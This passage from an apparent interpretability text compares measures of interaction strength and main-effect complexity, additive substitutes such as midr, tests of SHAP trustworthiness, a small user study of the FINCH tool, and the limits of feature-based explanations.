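- Main effect complexity: the number of parameters that straight-line segments need to reproduce 95 percent of a curve's variance. The average over all features gives more weight to curves with more variance.

The four-feature model uses 4 features, with an interaction strength of 9/22, or 0.41, and a main effect complexity of 1, the same as a linear model. The R package hstats reports a global statistic similar to interaction strength, the proportion of variability in the predictions that main effects don't explain.

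Molnar and colleagues searched for models of white wine quality, on a scale from 0 to 10, that were both accurate and simple. The search produced 27 models with different compromises, including these four:

| Model | Mean absolute error | Features | Interaction strength | Main effect complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, depth 8 | 0.41 | 11 | 0.64 | 4.2 |
| Boosted trees, depth 3 | 0.52 | 11 | 0.2 | 4.5 |
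| Support vector machine | 0.58 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Single decision tree | 0.59 | 4 | 0.2 | 2 |

For the most accurate model, one curve per feature would cover only 36 percent of the variance. Straight lines are enough to describe the support vector machine, but its error is larger. Sometimes a simpler model is just as accurate. On abalone data, a support vector machine with an interaction strength of 0.12 had the same mean squared error as a random forest with an interaction strength of 0.30.

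The results also depend on the choice of data. The interaction strength was at most 0.07 in models of daily bicycle rentals, whereas the average curves miss about 30 percent of the variance in the hourly model. Daily totals do not include the hour of the day, so models of them cannot show the interaction between hour and working day.

Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of interaction strength does not distinguish interactions between two features from those among larger sets, and that it can be high for a short decision tree. A tree with two levels of splits scored 0.22 on data about superconductors, although a person could read the whole tree at a glance. The score measures how badly a sum of curves describes the model, and other descriptions of the model may be shorter.

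### A readable substitute

The R package *midr* (Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa, 2025) approximates a model by the sum of a constant, a curve for each feature and, optionally, a surface for each pair of features. It fits all of these together by least squares to the model's predictions, rather than computing each curve separately, so the account has the highest coverage that such a sum can reach, apart from the limits of estimation. As in Hooker's decomposition, a surface cannot contain anything that a curve could express. For the four-feature model, the exact solution consists of x3, 2·x4 and 3·x1·x2.

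They tested the package on a small neural network with ten input features. The true function used five of them and included one interaction between two features. The substitute, with ten curves and 45 surfaces, missed 0.12 percent of the variance in the network's predictions on the 2,000 training rows and 0.53 percent on 2,000 new rows. This increase shows why coverage should be measured on rows not used to fit the substitute. The high coverage is unsurprising, since the true function's only interaction was pairwise and the substitute can represent pairwise interactions.

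The fit uses predictions only for real rows, so two models that agree on every case that can occur get the same account. Rozenfeld's three versions of one model, whose marginal Shapley values differed even in sign, would therefore get practically the same account. When Asashiba and colleagues repeated Apley's experiment with neural networks, the fitted curves stayed close to the true effects, as the accumulated curves did. However, an auditor who wants to know how a model handles strange inputs needs to see the differences that this method ignores.

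Ten curves and 45 surfaces are still too many to study one by one, and 16 features would produce 136 plots. In practice, one would rank the effects by size and keep the largest. In *A Detailed Survey of Machine Learning Interpretability through Feature Interactions*, Enouen and Liu describe additive models as a spectrum. As these models include interactions among more features, they become harder to interpret, but with interactions among enough features they can represent any function.

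Shapley values can be computed directly from a substitute of this kind, without sampling masks, by adding each feature's own curve to half of every surface that involves it. These scores describe the substitute and may be wrong for the original model if the substitute's coverage is low.

In *INSTASHAP*, Enouen and Liu use this connection to test whether SHAP is trustworthy. The test is to train an additive model, with one curve per feature, on the same data as the black box. If the additive model matches the black box's accuracy or reproduces its predictions, they consider SHAP generally trustworthy for that dataset. Otherwise, SHAP probably hides interactions. They report a large gap between the two models on a bird image classification task. For tabular data, they cite studies from 2022 in which models made of curves and pairwise surfaces often reached state-of-the-art accuracy.

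The test is too lenient in two respects. First, models with equal accuracy can make different predictions. The two abalone models had the same error but different interaction strengths, so an additive model could match the accuracy of a black box that contains interactions. A better test is whether the additive model reproduces the black box's predictions.

Correlated features cause the other difficulty. An additive model can reproduce X3 + 2·X4 exactly, but with conditional masking, which Enouen and Liu use, the SHAP score of X3 is 2·x3 − tanh(x4)/2. This score changes with x4 even though the two features do not interact in the function. This follows from Enouen and Liu's proofs that SHAP needs a conditional decomposition without interactions and that some additive functions lack one when features are correlated. With marginal masking, the SHAP scores of an additive function always match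 its curves.

### House prices and the choice of method

In the California housing model that Fumagalli and colleagues analysed, median income has almost no main effect but a strong full influence through its interactions with latitude and longitude. The two coordinates also have strong main effects. The main-effect curves alone would suggest that income hardly matters, and the full scores would not show that its influence depends on location. An account of this model needs at least the surfaces for income with each coordinate, and possibly a larger interaction that includes both coordinates, since only the two together identify a place.

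Latitude and longitude also had a negative pairwise score, which Fumagalli and colleagues interpret as redundancy. But X3 and X4 in the four-feature model also carry overlapping information, and the same calculation gives them a score of +4. With marginal masking, the score is negative when the effects of two correlated features tend to offset each other. California runs from north-west to south-east, so places farther north tend to lie farther west. A model in which prices fall towards both the north and the east would therefore produce a negative score.

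*FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) reports a different result for income. In its gradient boosting model of the same data, predicted house value rose steadily over much of the range of median income. The tool draws a kind of marginal plot, so the curve for income also reflects correlated features such as location. The model was also different, so we can't tell how much of the difference in results comes from the averaging.

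Fumagalli and colleagues reduce the choice of method to four questions:

1. Should the explanation cover one prediction or the model in general?
2. Should it score single features, groups of features or interactions?
3. Should it use baseline, marginal or conditional masking?
4. Should a score leave out larger interactions, include a share of them or include them in full?

For the model in general, one must also choose between the variance of its predictions and its accuracy. Some typical purposes lead to these answers:

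| Purpose | What to explain | Unit | Masking | Interactions | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide one predicted price | One prediction | Single features | Marginal | A share | SHAP |
| Draw the average effect of temperature | The prediction at each temperature | Single feature | Marginal | Left out | Partial dependence |
| Find the pairs behind the variation | Variance of the predictions | Pairs | Marginal | In full | Superset index |
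| Find a blood test to drop | Accuracy | Single features | Conditional | In full | Conditional importance |

One can use the questions to choose a suitable measurement, but not to decide how many an account needs. For the housing model, neither the pure nor the full score of income is enough by itself. One can add curves and surfaces until the coverage is high enough for the purpose, then check the cases that the account still predicts badly.

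### Whether people can read it

Coverage assumes that readers can combine the parts correctly. FINCH offers a little evidence on whether they can. For a single case, it plots the average prediction against one feature, such as the hour of the day. The user then adds features one at a time, and each new curve averages only the rows that resemble the case in the added features. An optional view splits the change between two curves into a constant shift, which is the new feature's main effect, and a remainder, which is its interaction with the earlier features. In the bicycle data, for example, winter lowers rentals overall, and the interaction lowers them further in the morning but raises them slightly in the evening.

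Kleinau and colleagues tested the tool with five machine learning experts, who followed a tutorial and then explored diabetes data by themselves. All five came to understand the successive curves, some with help. All five struggled with the separate interaction effect, and only three eventually felt they understood it. These results suggest that curves for subgroups are easier to read than isolated interaction components. This evidence is tentative because the study was very small, did not compare the tool with another display and relied largely on participants' own reports of their understanding. One participant had also helped define the tool's requirements. Still, people without these experts' training are unlikely to find an interaction component easier to understand.

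### Questions that need other methods

Relevance, effects and interactions all describe how the output depends on the inputs, but not where that dependence came from. For example, the bicycle model's curves show a single leisure peak on days off, but they don't show which of the recorded hours led the network to predict it. Data attribution methods address this by estimating the influence of individual training examples.

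Feature-based methods also cannot reveal the computation inside a model. A program that multiplies out the house price formula and one that looks up the four prices in a table have identical components. Enouen and Liu distinguish asking which inputs contributed to a prediction from asking which structures inside a network control it. Mechanistic interpretability addresses the second question by studying the internal representations and algorithms of particular networks.

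Someone whose loan application was rejected may want to know the smallest change that would reverse the decision. Molnar (2022), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretable Machine Learning*, calls this a counterfactual explanation and describes a search that finds several such changes with different trade-offs. Scores do not identify the smallest change. When x1 = x2 = x3 = 1 and x4 = 0.75, the four-feature model predicts 5.5, and X1 and X4 both have a SHAP score of 1.5. If the decision changes when the prediction falls to 4, lowering X1 by 0.5 is enough, but X4 must fall by 0.75. A complete account of the model would contain the information needed to find the smallest change, but one would still have to search for it.

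No account of the model establishes causes in the world. Enouen and Liu point out that causal claims require causal assumptions, which most interpretability methods lack, and that someone with a perfect causal model would not need the black box. Even an account of the four-feature model with 100 percent coverage would be the same whether X3 causes X4 or X4 causes X3.
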